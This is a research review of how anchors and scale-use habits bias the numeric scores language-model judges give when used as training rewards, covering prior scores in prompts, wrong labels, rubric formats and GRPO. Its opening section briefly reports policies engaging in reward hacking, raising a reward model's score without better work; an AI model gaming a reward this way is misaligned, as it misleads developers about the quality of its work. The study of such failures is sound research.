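# Anchoring and scale-use biases in numeric rewards from language-model judges

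## How a language model's score becomes a reward

A language-model judge is a language model that follows grading instructions to evaluate a piece of work, such as a summary or a record of what a software agent did. Developers use judges to compare systems, filter data and, increasingly, train other models. In training, the judge's verdict is a number, called a numeric reward, and the training process adjusts the parameters of a second model, called the policy, so that its later answers earn higher rewards. The policy has no other information about what counts as good work, so anything that changes the reward without a matching difference in quality also changes what the policy is trained to do.

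An anchor is a number or scored example in the judge's prompt that shifts the judge's score but has no bearing on the quality of the work. Scale-use bias is any consistent pattern in how a judge uses a scale that does not come from differences in quality, such as giving 4 out of 5 to both good and mediocre answers. Both act at particular points between the judge's prompt and the policy's update.

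### Where no checker exists

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every attempt, and in some fields an ordinary program can supply it. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes the usual arrangement for a reasoning model. In mathematics, the model writes its final answer in a box and a rule checks it; in competitive programming, the code has to pass test cases. The developers did not use learned reward models for these tasks because they had seen policies raise a reward model's score without doing better work, a failure known as reward hacking. For general requests, where they had no such rule, they used reward models, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final training stage, again for fear of reward hacking.

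Much of what people want from a language model can't be checked automatically. The quality of a reply to a medical question depends on its accuracy, completeness, tone and safety, which can't be judged by comparing strings. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses medicine and science as test cases for this reason. Human graders could judge such replies, but *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) estimates that labels from a language model cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Its results also suggest that the cheaper labels are good enough for training. Human evaluators preferred summaries from a policy trained on AI feedback to those from a model that had only been fine-tuned 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a policy trained on human feedback. When they compared the two policies directly, they split evenly. Language-model judges still aren't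 neutral, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that AI feedback inherits many of the problems of human feedback.

### From the prompt to a digit

Suppose the policy has written a summary of a news article. The judge's prompt normally contains the task, the answer, a rubric (a description of what each score means or which criteria count) and a score range (the lowest and highest numbers the judge may give). *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) provides an early template. Its prompt starts with an instruction to rate one summary on one metric, followed by a definition of the metric (coherence, from 1 to 5), evaluation steps that the model wrote beforehand, the article and the summary. It ends with the word "Coherence" and a blank for the score. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) uses a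 newer format with a range of 0 to 5, six verbal bands from "unacceptable" to "excellent", and a structured reply that contains the score, an accept-or-reject flag and a rationale. Some prompts also include a reference answer, which is an example answer that may come with its own score.

The judge receives all of this as one stretch of text, with no separate channels for the answer under review and the administrative details around it. A score left over from an earlier round can therefore shift the next one, an effect Kapetanovic and colleagues measured.

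A language model does not compute a score in the way a calculator would. At each step it assigns a probability to every token, a word or fragment of a word, that could come next. At the blank in the form, most of the probability normally falls on the digits of the scale. The simplest procedure takes the most likely digit and throws the rest away. An alternative is the probability-weighted score, the average of the possible scores, each weighted by the probability the judge gives it:

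score = p(s₁) × s₁ + p(s₂) × s₂ + … + p(sₙ) × sₙ

Suppose the judge scores a summary and assigns probability 0.2 to a score of 3, 0.5 to 4 and 0.3 to 5. The most likely digit is 4, and the weighted score is 0.6 + 2.0 + 1.5 = 4.1. For a weaker summary, the judge might assign probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 to the same digits. The most likely digit is still 4, but the weighted score is 3.7.

G-Eval applied the idea of weighting each possible score by its probability to the evaluation of generated text in 2023. Liu and colleagues had noticed that a single digit often dominated the scores, such as 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, and that models returned whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals. GPT-4's token probabilities were not available at the time, so for GPT-4, the main judge in their experiments, they sampled twenty replies and used the frequency of each score instead. On a benchmark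 of summaries with human ratings, weighting raised the rank correlation with those ratings only slightly for GPT-4, from 0.502 to 0.514, and more for the older GPT-3.5, from 0.346 to 0.401.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the average of a judge's probability distribution with its most likely verdict across four judges. The average was more accurate at picking the answer that people preferred in 92 of 120 cases. When GPT-4o scored one answer at a time without first writing an explanation, using the average raised its accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0%. For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose from 72.2% to 79.3%. The advantage shrinks when the judge reasons in writing before it scores, because nearly all the probability is then on one digit. The standard deviation of GPT-4o's distribution,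 rescaled to 0–1, was 0.039 with reasoning and 0.103 without.

Probability-weighted averaging is still used on wider scales too. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) applies it to alignment ratings from 0 to 100, where probabilities of 60% on 30 and 40% on 40 produce a score of 34. The average retains information that a single score discards, but it cannot correct a biased distribution. If an anchor shifts all the probabilities towards lower scores, the average falls too.

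### Scores, checklists and comparisons

The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) sorts judges by how many candidates they are given at once and by whether they return a score, a ranking or a selection. For training, the practical choice is between an overall score, a checklist and a comparison.

The most direct method is to use the judge's overall score as the reward. Gunjal and colleagues call their version "Direct-Likert", after the rating scales used in questionnaires. The judge reads the question and the answer and outputs a number from 1 to 10, which the training code rescales to between 0 and 1. Lee and colleagues also had a judge rate answers from 1 to 10, but they averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each, and rescaled the result to between −1 and 1.

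With a checklist, the judge decides for each criterion whether the answer satisfies it, and a formula combines the verdicts:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Each c is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 otherwise, and each w is the criterion's weight. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. An answer that meets one essential and one optional criterion but misses an important one earns 1.3 / 2.0 = 0.65. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the common setup for open-ended tasks, in which the judge is called once per criterion and writes a short critique followed by "true" or "false". The judge can also rate each criterion from 0 to 10, which brings back a numerical scale, now applied to each criterion instead of the whole answer.

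Gunjal and colleagues also mixed the two designs by showing the judge the full list of criteria and asking it for one overall rating from 1 to 10. They trained policies on health questions and tested them on 1,000 others with detailed marking criteria. The policy trained on ratings made without a reference answer or criteria scored 23.9%. The score rose to 31.7% when the judge's prompt included a reference answer, and to 35.9% when it included a list of criteria that another model had derived from reference answers. The range was 1 to 10 in all three cases, so the differences came from the other contents of the prompt.

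A checklist does not eliminate scale-use bias. Many systems replace the hard yes or no with a measure of the judge's confidence, and *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can give criteria unequal influence. For each criterion, the paper measures the gap between the average score of answers that meet it and the average score of answers that do not. A criterion with a gap of 20 counts twice as much in the total as one with a gap of 10, even though both have the same official weight. Rescaling every criterion to the same gap can make the ranking worse. When Fan and colleagues did this for the judge Mistral-7B, using the true labels, the share of answer groups that the reward ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset, partly because dividing by a small gap magnifies the noise in that criterion.

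In a comparison, the judge sees two answers and indicates the better one. Lee and colleagues took the probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2", then repeated the call with the answers in reverse order and averaged the results, because the order alone can change the outcome. This method avoids a numerical range, but it doesn't give each answer its own reward. The standard remedy is to train a separate reward model on many such comparisons, which then outputs a number for any single answer. As the policy changes, however, its answers become less like those the reward model was trained on, and the reward model becomes outdated. Lee and colleagues argued for taking scores directly from the judge for this reason. Comparisons also lose information. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that one can derive a preference from two completed checklists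 but cannot tell from a preference which criteria either answer met.

### From the reward to the policy

A reward changes nothing until a training method turns it into an update. The method that recurs most often in this field is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy answers the same prompt several times; Gunjal and colleagues drew 16 answers per prompt, *DeepSeekMath* 64. The judge scores each answer, and the training code then computes an advantage for each:

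Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here rᵢ is the reward of answer i, and G is the number of answers in the group. The mean is the baseline, so an answer whose reward is above it gets a positive advantage and one whose reward is below it gets a negative advantage. The standard deviation, std, measures how far the group's rewards typically lie from their mean. Dividing by it expresses each reward's difference from the mean in standard deviations.

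If the summary that scored 4.1 is grouped with three others that scored 3.6, 3.2 and 3.1, the mean is 3.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.39. The advantages are roughly 1.52, 0.25, −0.76 and −1.02. GRPO assigns each advantage to every token of its summary, and the update makes the tokens of the first two summaries more likely and those of the last two less likely, in proportion to these values. A limit on the size of each step and a penalty for moving away from a reference version of the model keep the changes moderate.

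Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, explain that subtracting the mean reduces noise without changing what the training optimises, apart from a constant factor that the learning rate can absorb. Dividing by the standard deviation does change what is optimised, because it alters how much weight easy and hard prompts receive, and a variant called Dr. GRPO omits this step. Implementations that keep it usually add a small constant to the denominator, as *OR Else* (2026) does, to avoid dividing by zero when all the rewards in a group are identical. Since the formula uses only differences within a group, a bias in the judge's scores can cancel out if it affects all the answers alike, but can do real damage if it affects them differently.

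GRPO is not the only option. Lee and colleagues used REINFORCE, an older method that also subtracts a baseline from the reward.

### Anchors and response styles in people

The word "anchoring" comes from research on human judgement. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) had participants watch a wheel of fortune stop at a number unrelated to the question they would be asked, then estimate the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. They proposed that people start from the number in front of them and adjust away from it, but not far enough. Kapetanovic and colleagues note that the effect has also appeared in courtroom sentencing and property valuation, and that it persists among experts and among people who know about it.

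Survey researchers also describe response habits that don't involve an anchor. Respondents who show central tendency keep to the middle of the scale whatever the question, while those who show extreme responding prefer its end points. Two people with the same opinion may therefore give different answers.

Language-model judges produce patterns that look much like human rating biases, but the causes may differ. The 3s that dominated Liu and colleagues' scores would look like central tendency in a questionnaire. A person may avoid the ends of a scale out of caution, whereas a model may favour certain digits simply because they were more common in its training text. Similarly, a judge's score may follow an earlier one because the model adjusts too little from a starting point, or because it learned from human writing that second reviews tend to agree with first ones, which is often true and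 sometimes sensible to rely on. Kapetanovic and colleagues cite work that traces anchoring in numerical estimates to the early layers of the network, but this location does not show that the effect arises as it does in people. The human terms are useful for describing the scores, but only a test on the judge can settle whether a remedy that helps human raters will also help the judge.

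## Earlier scores left in the judge's prompt

In many systems, a judge scores a model's answer, and if the score is below the pass mark, the model revises the answer and the judge scores it again. The software may copy the old score into the judge's next prompt as a record. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested whether including the old score changes the new one, and found that it did for most of the judges they tried.

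### Three versions of one prompt

The experiment used 20 fixed texts, five each from summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. The researchers asked GPT-5.2 for competent but unexceptional work and regenerated any texts that were uniformly excellent or poor. Eight other models then scored each text from 0 to 5, with 4.0 as the acceptance threshold.

Each judge scored every text with three prompts. The baseline prompt contained the task, the text and the rubric. The revision prompt added a note that the text was a revision. The metadata prompt contained that note, an attempt number from 1 to 4, and a prior score that the researchers drew at random from 0 up to 3.99. They kept it below 4.0 because accepted work would not normally come back for another round. They made 100 calls for every combination of judge, text, prompt and temperature (a setting that controls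 how random a model's word choices are). With four temperatures, that came to 192,000 calls, of which 185,271 returned a usable score.

The random draw matters because, in a live system, low earlier scores mostly belong to weak answers. If a judge gives such an answer a low score, it may have followed the earlier score or assessed the answer itself, and the logs don't show which. A random score is unrelated to the quality of the text, and the text is the same under all three prompts, so a judge that relies only on the text should give the same average score each time. However, the judges couldn't have known that the earlier score was random, because the prompt presented it as a genuine evaluation.

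### How far the scores moved

The table compares the metadata prompt with the baseline.

| Judge | Shift in average score | 95% interval | Change in acceptance (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.29 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.40 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.06 |
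| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.74 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to +0.038 | +4.19 |

The intervals describe how much each result depends on the choice of texts. The researchers resampled the 20 texts instead of the calls, because a hundred calls about one summary give a precise average for that summary but no information about other summaries. Claude 4.5 Sonnet has by far the widest interval because its shift varied a good deal from text to text. Llama-3.1-8B shows no reliable shift. Size doesn't explain this, since scores from the smaller Llama-3.2-3B shifted by a quarter of a point and those from the much larger Llama-3.3-70B hardly shifted. The figure for Llama-3.2-3B needs some caution, because at least one reply had no usable score in 27.4% of its matched sets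 of three calls.

Acceptance depends on both the size of the shift and how many scores lie close to 4.0. Gemma-2-9B's average fell by only 0.072, but its acceptance rate dropped by almost six points. The two positive changes at the bottom of the table are small enough that the choice of texts could have produced them. If the score is used as a reward, these shifts may not cancel out within a GRPO group, because earlier scores usually differ between answers.

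The drop in scores also varied with the kind of text. Averaged over the judges, scores fell by 0.338 for factual answers, 0.322 for summarisation and 0.282 for creative writing, but by only 0.047 for code review. This may be because a judge can check claims about code against the code itself, and so relies less on outside cues. But each category had only five texts, so the particular code samples could explain the difference just as well. Temperature had no consistent effect.

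### A step or a pull

If judges anchor in the way that Tversky and Kahneman proposed for people, the new score should be a weighted average:

score = (1 − w) × s + w × a

Here s is the score the judge would have given without the metadata, a is the earlier score, and w is the weight on it. If the pull is proportional, an earlier score of 1.0 lowers the new score far more than one of 3.9 does. Alternatively, the presence of a failed attempt might lower the new score by a fixed amount, whatever the earlier score was.

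To tell these apart, Kapetanovic and colleagues took a creative-writing text on which GPT-4.1 reacted strongly and set the prior score to 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9, with 100 calls for each. GPT-4.1 averaged 5.00 with the baseline prompt, 4.80 with the revision prompt and 4.358 with the metadata prompt. They also recorded the probabilities of the score's first digit. In the baseline, 5 had a probability of 0.926 and 4 had 0.074. With the metadata, the probability of 4 rose to 1.000 (to three decimal places), and raising the prior score by one point changed that probability by about 0.0002.

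GPT-4.1's scores for this text fit a step from 5 to somewhere in the 4s better than a pull proportional to the distance from the prior score. The four prior scores average 2.475, so under a proportional pull, the drop of 0.642 from 5.00 implies a weight of about 0.25 on the prior score. With that weight, GPT-4.1 should have given about 3.98 after a prior score of 1.0 and 4.72 after one of 3.9, and some probability should have appeared on the digit 3, but none did. A weak pull could still be present in the decimals, because scores such as 4.1 and 4.8 share a first digit.

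A summarisation text about relativity produced the opposite pattern in the same judge. GPT-4.1's average fell from 4.245 to 3.817, and each additional point in the prior score raised the new score by 0.267. The drop implies a weight of 0.24, so a proportional pull fits this text almost exactly. Two texts can't settle which pattern is more common. The Llama models add little evidence. Llama-3.2-3B's average fell by 0.120 on the creative-writing text but hardly varied with the prior score's value. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B barely moved, so their flat response is no evidence of a threshold.

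The experiment also cannot show that the prior score caused the drop. The metadata prompt differs from the revision prompt in its layout and attempt number as well as in the prior score, and "attempt 4" might lower a judge's score by itself. On the creative-writing text, the revision note alone accounted for 0.20 of the 0.642 drop. A clean test would keep the layout and attempt number but replace the prior score with a number unrelated to evaluation. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) used a control of this type for factual questions, replacing the anchor with a string of Xs with the same number of tokens so that only the numerical content changed.

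A more mundane explanation is a ceiling effect. If a text scores 5.00 in the baseline, any disturbance can only lower its score. Kapetanovic and colleagues looked at the 60 combinations of judge and text with a baseline average of at least 3.0 and below 4.5, where scores could move in both directions. Scores fell in 50 of them, and the average change across all 60 was a drop of 0.227. In the full set of 160 combinations, drops tended to be larger near the ceiling, but the interval for that relationship included zero after adjusting for judge and category. The ceiling may enlarge the effect in places, but it can't explain all of it.

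All the prior scores were below the acceptance threshold, so the experiment did not test whether a high earlier score would raise a judge's marks. High and low scores may not have equal and opposite effects. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) found that labelled examples in the prompt of an accept-or-reject judge could inflate acceptance but not reduce it.

### Reasoning and warnings

The researchers tested two prompt changes on the relativity text. In one, they told GPT-4.1 to analyse each criterion separately, with evidence, before scoring. In the other, they explicitly warned it to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision notes.

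| Prompt | Baseline | With metadata | Shift | Change per point of prior score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 | +0.267 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.633 | +0.506 |
| Warning | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 | −0.007 |

Step-by-step reasoning increased the shift by almost half and nearly doubled the effect of the prior score's value. In a linear fit to the results, GPT-4.1's score is about 3.1 after a prior score of 1.0 and about 4.5 after a prior score of 3.9. The prior score may have more influence when the judge writes out its analysis because it can bias each remark about a criterion before the judge gives its final score.

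With the warning, the metadata still lowered GPT-4.1's scores, but the size of the drop no longer depended on the prior score's value. The average was 0.457 below the baseline with the same warning. Because the warning also raised that baseline, comparing only the prompts with metadata would make the warning look effective, since their average rose from 3.817 to 4.043.

### Wrong labels in a compliance system

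Kapetanovic and colleagues also used 441 cases from a system that checks messaging campaigns for compliance. People had labeled each case compliant, drifting or prohibited, and these labels served as the correct answers. An older classifier, built on Llama-3-8B, had matched the human label in 49.66% of cases.

GPT-4.1 first reviewed the 222 cases that the classifier had got wrong. It corrected 48 of them (21.62%) without any metadata and 22.97% with the revision note. When the prompt also included the classifier's wrong label, GPT-4.1 corrected 25 cases (11.26%), about half as many as without metadata, and repeated the wrong label in 81.53% of cases instead of 65.77%.

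For the 219 cases that the classifier had got right, the researchers supplied one of the two wrong labels. GPT-4.1's accuracy on these cases fell from 76.26% to 68.49%. Of the 167 cases GPT-4.1 had classified correctly without metadata, 17 changed to the wrong label supplied in the prompt.

The warning did help here. With the warning, accuracy was 74.43% whether or not the prompt included the wrong label, although seven of 163 previously correct cases still switched to that label. With step-by-step reasoning, the wrong label lowered accuracy by 5.48 points, but the data don't establish that this is different from the 7.76 points lost with the standard prompt. For the same judge, then, a warning that failed on a numerical score worked on a choice between three categories. Perhaps a model can set aside a specific label more easily than a general hint that the work is poor, but nobody has tested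 this.

### When an earlier score is evidence

In these experiments, every prior score was random and every earlier label was wrong, but real scores are usually not random and real labels are usually right. An earlier score is a second reading of similar work, so it gives a judge useful information, as a colleague's mark does for an examiner. On this view, it is sensible for a judge to move towards an earlier score, and doing so led to errors in the experiments only because the information supplied was bad.

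The compliance data partly support this defence. Without metadata, GPT-4.1 was right in 48 cases of one group and 167 of the other, or 48.8% overall, while the old classifier was right in 49.66%. The two were about equally accurate, so the classifier's label deserved roughly as much weight as GPT-4.1's own reading. Because the researchers never supplied a correct label, they measured only the harm from trusting the classifier and not the benefit.

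For numerical scores, statistics offers a rule. Suppose the judge's own estimate has an error variance of V, the earlier score has an error variance of U, and the two errors are unrelated. The most accurate combination gives the earlier score this weight:

w = V / (V + U)

Two equally noisy readings should each get a weight of one half. GPT-4.1's weight of about a quarter on the relativity text would be right if the earlier score were three times as noisy as its own reading. The step on the creative-writing text is harder to defend, since a prior score of 1.0 indicates much lower quality than one of 3.9. The step would make sense only if the useful information were that the earlier version had failed, but a revision is meant to fix what failed.

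The rule also assumes that the errors in the two scores are unrelated. But in a revision loop the same model often gives both scores, so a misreading in the first round is likely to recur in the second, and the old score adds little information. The old score also belongs to an earlier draft, so a policy that turned a bad draft into a good answer would get a lower reward than one that wrote the same answer on the first attempt.

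Preiss and Yang (2026), in *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, tested what happens when the supplied score is correct. They had Llama and Falcon models rate 98 health research papers from 1 to 4 and compared the ratings with those of specialists. When the prompt contained the specialists' rounded score, agreement rose in all seven settings they selected, from 63.9% to 84.4% for the largest model, Llama-3.1-405B. They also supplied every score from 1 to 4 in turn. The models returned the supplied score in 31.89% of cases, only slightly above the 25% expected from a reviewer that ignored it.

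Supplying a correct score improved the models' ratings, but it improved the reasons behind them much less. Preiss and Yang measured how many of the weaknesses listed by the specialists appeared in the reviews, from 0 for none to 1 for all. Among papers that the models had at first rated too highly, coverage was 0.240 where the supplied score corrected the rating and 0.204 where it did not, so the models lowered their ratings without finding most of the weaknesses that justified doing so.

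Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, found the same gap in proofreading. Six models counted the errors in 123 passages of English learners' writing. In a follow-up with 83 passages, stating the true number in the prompt raised a measure of agreement with the correct count by 0.22 on average, but raised a measure of whether the models had made the right corrections by only 0.04. False numbers also changed the counts. Raising the stated count by four raised the reported count by 3.28 to 3.74 for GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but by no more than 0.21 for two Gemini models. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one error when the prompt gave no number. When told there were six, it reported the same error and invented five more. Yang's prompt states the number as fact and tells the model to find that many errors,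 so part of the effect may be the model following instructions.

Relying on an outside number makes most sense when the judge has no other information. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) measured this reliance with an index that is 0 when an anchor has no effect and 1 when estimates move as far as the anchor does. The median index for the open model gpt-oss-120B was exactly 0 on general-knowledge questions and between 0.90 and 1.01 on questions about invented quantities. People score about 0.49. Scoring an essay or a summary falls between these two cases, since the judge has the text but no single correct score to recall.

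Direct evidence does not always override an earlier assessment, though. In a case from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge that could run its own checks evaluated a database migration, confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, and gave the work 0.99. When the prompt included one false remark from an earlier screening, the judge confirmed the same 200 rows but gave 0.70. The lower score is hard to describe as a rational use of evidence, because the judge had already verified the point in question.

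The defence therefore justifies giving a trustworthy earlier score some weight, but not letting the judge set that weight. A developer who values the old score can average it with a fresh one in code, where the weight is known and stays the same for every answer.

### Where anchoring arises inside a model

Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, reported that hints with high or low figures consistently moved the estimates of stronger models. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, looked for where in the network this happens. They wrote 100 questions with anchors. A typical one asks whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords and then asks for the number. Others begin with an irrelevant figure, such as a slot machine result. They counted a question as anchored only if the shift was both statistically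 reliable and fairly large. The share of anchored questions ranged from 22.0% for the reasoning model Qwen3-235B to 60.5% for the tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B.

Huang and colleagues then traced the effect in Llama-3.1-8B with activation patching. In this method, researchers run the model normally, run it again with part of the input corrupted, and then restore the original internal values for one token at one layer at a time. If the original answer returns, it depends on information at that layer and token. The words "higher" and "lower" and the anchor itself mattered only in the layers before the middle ones, where a network is still combining tokens into meaningful units. They concluded that anchoring is a shallow effect.

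That conclusion rests on ten questions and one model. Owusu and colleagues used a related method on 100 multiple-choice questions and four models. They found that the relevant connections were again concentrated in the early layers in Llama models, but in the middle and later layers in Qwen models. Low and high anchors acted largely through the same connections. About two thirds of the most important 5% for one were also among the most important for the other. If the same holds for judges, a high earlier score should be able to raise a mark through largely the same connections through which a low one reduces it.

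It is uncertain whether it holds for judges. Llama-3.1-8B, the model Huang and colleagues traced, was anchored on 34.7% of their questions, but it is the only judge for which Kapetanovic and colleagues found no reliable shift. A model's susceptibility to anchoring in factual estimates evidently doesn't predict its susceptibility in grading.

The evidence on reasoning also differs between factual questions and judging. Huang and colleagues found the lowest rates of anchoring in reasoning models. A prompt that made the model set out a standard before it answered cut the rate from 34.7% to 24.7% for Llama-3.1-8B but had no effect on Qwen2.5-7B. As a judge, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 still lost 0.269 points because of the metadata, and step-by-step analysis made GPT-4.1 worse. A rubric score lacks the independent check that a model has on a factual answer, which it can reach by other lines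 of reasoning, and the model may use the earlier score in its reasoning.

### Scores that pull the next score

An earlier score can come from the same reply as well as from a previous round. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (*Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, 2024) asked GPT-4 to rate news summaries from 1 to 10 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, in that order and in a single reply. The coherence score was therefore already in GPT-4's context when it generated the consistency score. The two scores had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human raters.

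A high correlation can also arise without any anchor. If the judge forms one overall impression of a summary, all four scores will reflect it, which researchers who study human raters call the halo effect. Stureborg and colleagues got better evidence on anchoring by changing the order of the scores. When GPT-3.5 scored coherence first, its rank correlation with experts was 0.400. When it scored coherence second, third and fourth, the correlation was 0.391, 0.359 and 0.368. The decline suggests that earlier scores do interfere, though by much less than the figure of 0.979 would suggest. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) also weakens the contrast with people. It found that language models' essay scores showed no more halo than those of trained human raters.

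Stureborg and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 score summaries from 1 to 100. Most of the 64,000 scores were between 70 and 100, with peaks at round values such as 90 and 95, and the models rarely used scores below 60. A judge that uses only a few values has to jump between them as its scores move towards an anchor, which may partly explain why GPT-4.1's response to a prior score sometimes looks like a step.

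### Newer models

The closest test of models from late 2026 uses factual questions instead of grading. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) asked 50 questions with anchors 1.5 times too high or too low, and presented the same numbers either as the output of a random generator or as figures from a reliable source. This distinguishes models whose answers depend on the source's reliability from models whose answers follow any number. On a similar index of 0 to 1, the random numbers had an effect of about 0.95 on the small open model Qwen3-8B, but little effect on GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. However, GPT-6.1 Sol could already answer many of the questions correctly, so the anchors had less room to affect its answers.

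Changing the reply format did not consistently reduce the effect. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, the effect fell to 0.338 for Qwen3-8B but rose from 0.039 to 0.197 for gpt-oss-120B.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) did test recent models as judges, but its "bandwagon" test used a different cue, a signal of popular support for the worse of two answers. The cue changed 15 more verdicts per 100 than chance would for GPT-3.5 Turbo, six more for Claude Sonnet 5.5, five more for Gemini 3.8 Flash and one more for GPT-6.1 Sol. Newer judges seem less affected by this kind of cue. But these judges had two answers to compare, whereas a judge scoring a single answer can measure it only against the rubric and whatever else the prompt contains.

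Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with random prior scores on GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested eight judges, which included no Gemini models and only one dedicated reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1.

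## Scored example answers, rubric order and score labels

Adding one example of a 4-point answer to the prompt of a judge that scored financial advice changed its scores for unrelated answers. This observation led Li, Dou and colleagues to test how much a judge's scores depend on the way its prompt presents the scale (*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). Kapetanovic and colleagues put random prior scores in their prompts, whereas developers add example answers and rubrics on purpose, to show the judge what good work looks like. Some changes to these examples and rubrics ought to change the scores, and it is difficult to tell the useful changes from the harmful ones.

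### One prompt, changed a part at a time

The baseline prompt told the judge to write feedback on an answer and then give it a whole number from 1 to 5. The rubric described the scores in ascending order and labelled them with Arabic numerals, and there was no reference answer. Li and colleagues at Ant Group changed one part at a time. They listed the rubric in descending or random order, replaced the numerals with letters or Roman numerals, or added a reference answer marked with a score from 1 to 5. Descending order changes only the order of the lines in the rubric, so 5 is still the best score.

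The five judges were GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B. They scored answers from four benchmarks: BiGGen Bench (2,780 answers), FLASK (2,001), MT Bench and Vicuna Bench (320 each). BiGGen Bench and FLASK come with human scores. Li and colleagues also compared the judges on all four benchmarks with GPT-4.1, using its majority score from three runs. The human scores are a fairer test because GPT-4.1's prompt contained a reference answer marked 5, which may favour judges that receive the same reference.

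To measure the changes, they used two quantities. The flip rate is the share of answers whose score differs between the baseline and the altered prompt. The mean absolute deviation is the average size of the difference, ignoring its sign:

flip rate = (number of changed scores) / n

mean absolute deviation = (|b₁ − a₁| + |b₂ − a₂| + … + |bₙ − aₙ|) / n

Here a is an answer's baseline score, b is its score with the altered prompt, and n is the number of answers. Take five invented answers:

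| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline prompt | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Altered prompt | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Human score | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

Three of the five scores changed, so the flip rate is 60%. The mean absolute deviation is (0 + 1 + 0 + 2 + 1) / 5 = 0.8. Neither figure shows that the scores rose by 0.4 on average, and neither depends on the human scores. Here the altered prompt is better, because it reduces the judge's average error from 0.6 to 0.2. If the human scores had matched the baseline, the same three changes would all have been errors.

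For GPT-4o on BiGGen Bench, a reference answer marked 5 changed 45.54% of the scores, and using Roman numerals as score labels changed 16.51%. Li and colleagues set the temperature to 0 to keep the scores stable, but even then a model may not return the same score twice. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026), GPT-5.4 scored four answers to find the best one. At temperature 0, averaging eight scores per answer instead of using one raised its accuracy from 72.5% to 77.1%, which could not happen if the eight scores were always identical. Some of the GPT-4o scores that changed under Roman numerals might therefore have changed even with the same prompt.

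The reference answer had a much larger effect, changing almost half the scores, and the new scores agreed better with human scores. On BiGGen Bench, GPT-4o's rank correlation with the human scores was 0.569 with the baseline prompt and 0.605 when Li and colleagues added a reference answer marked 5 and took the majority of three runs. On FLASK, the correlation rose from 0.553 to 0.634. The majority vote may account for part of the gain.

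### Which way a reference answer pulls

FLASK supplies reference answers only for the top score, so Li and colleagues produced answers for scores 1 to 4. Either GPT-4.1 or GPT-4o wrote each answer to fit the rubric's description of its score, and the other model checked the fit. If an answer failed the check, the researchers repeated the procedure.

When the reference answer was marked from 1 to 4, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen models tended to give scores close to that mark, as if it were an anchor. A reference marked 5 did not pull their scores to 5 in the same way. DeepSeek-V3 gave 5 to more than half the answers when it had no reference, and did so less often when it saw a reference marked 5. Psychologists call a judgement's movement towards a comparison assimilation and its movement away contrast, and both seem to occur here. A reference marked 5 shows the judge what that score requires,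 so answers that would otherwise look excellent may look worse by comparison.

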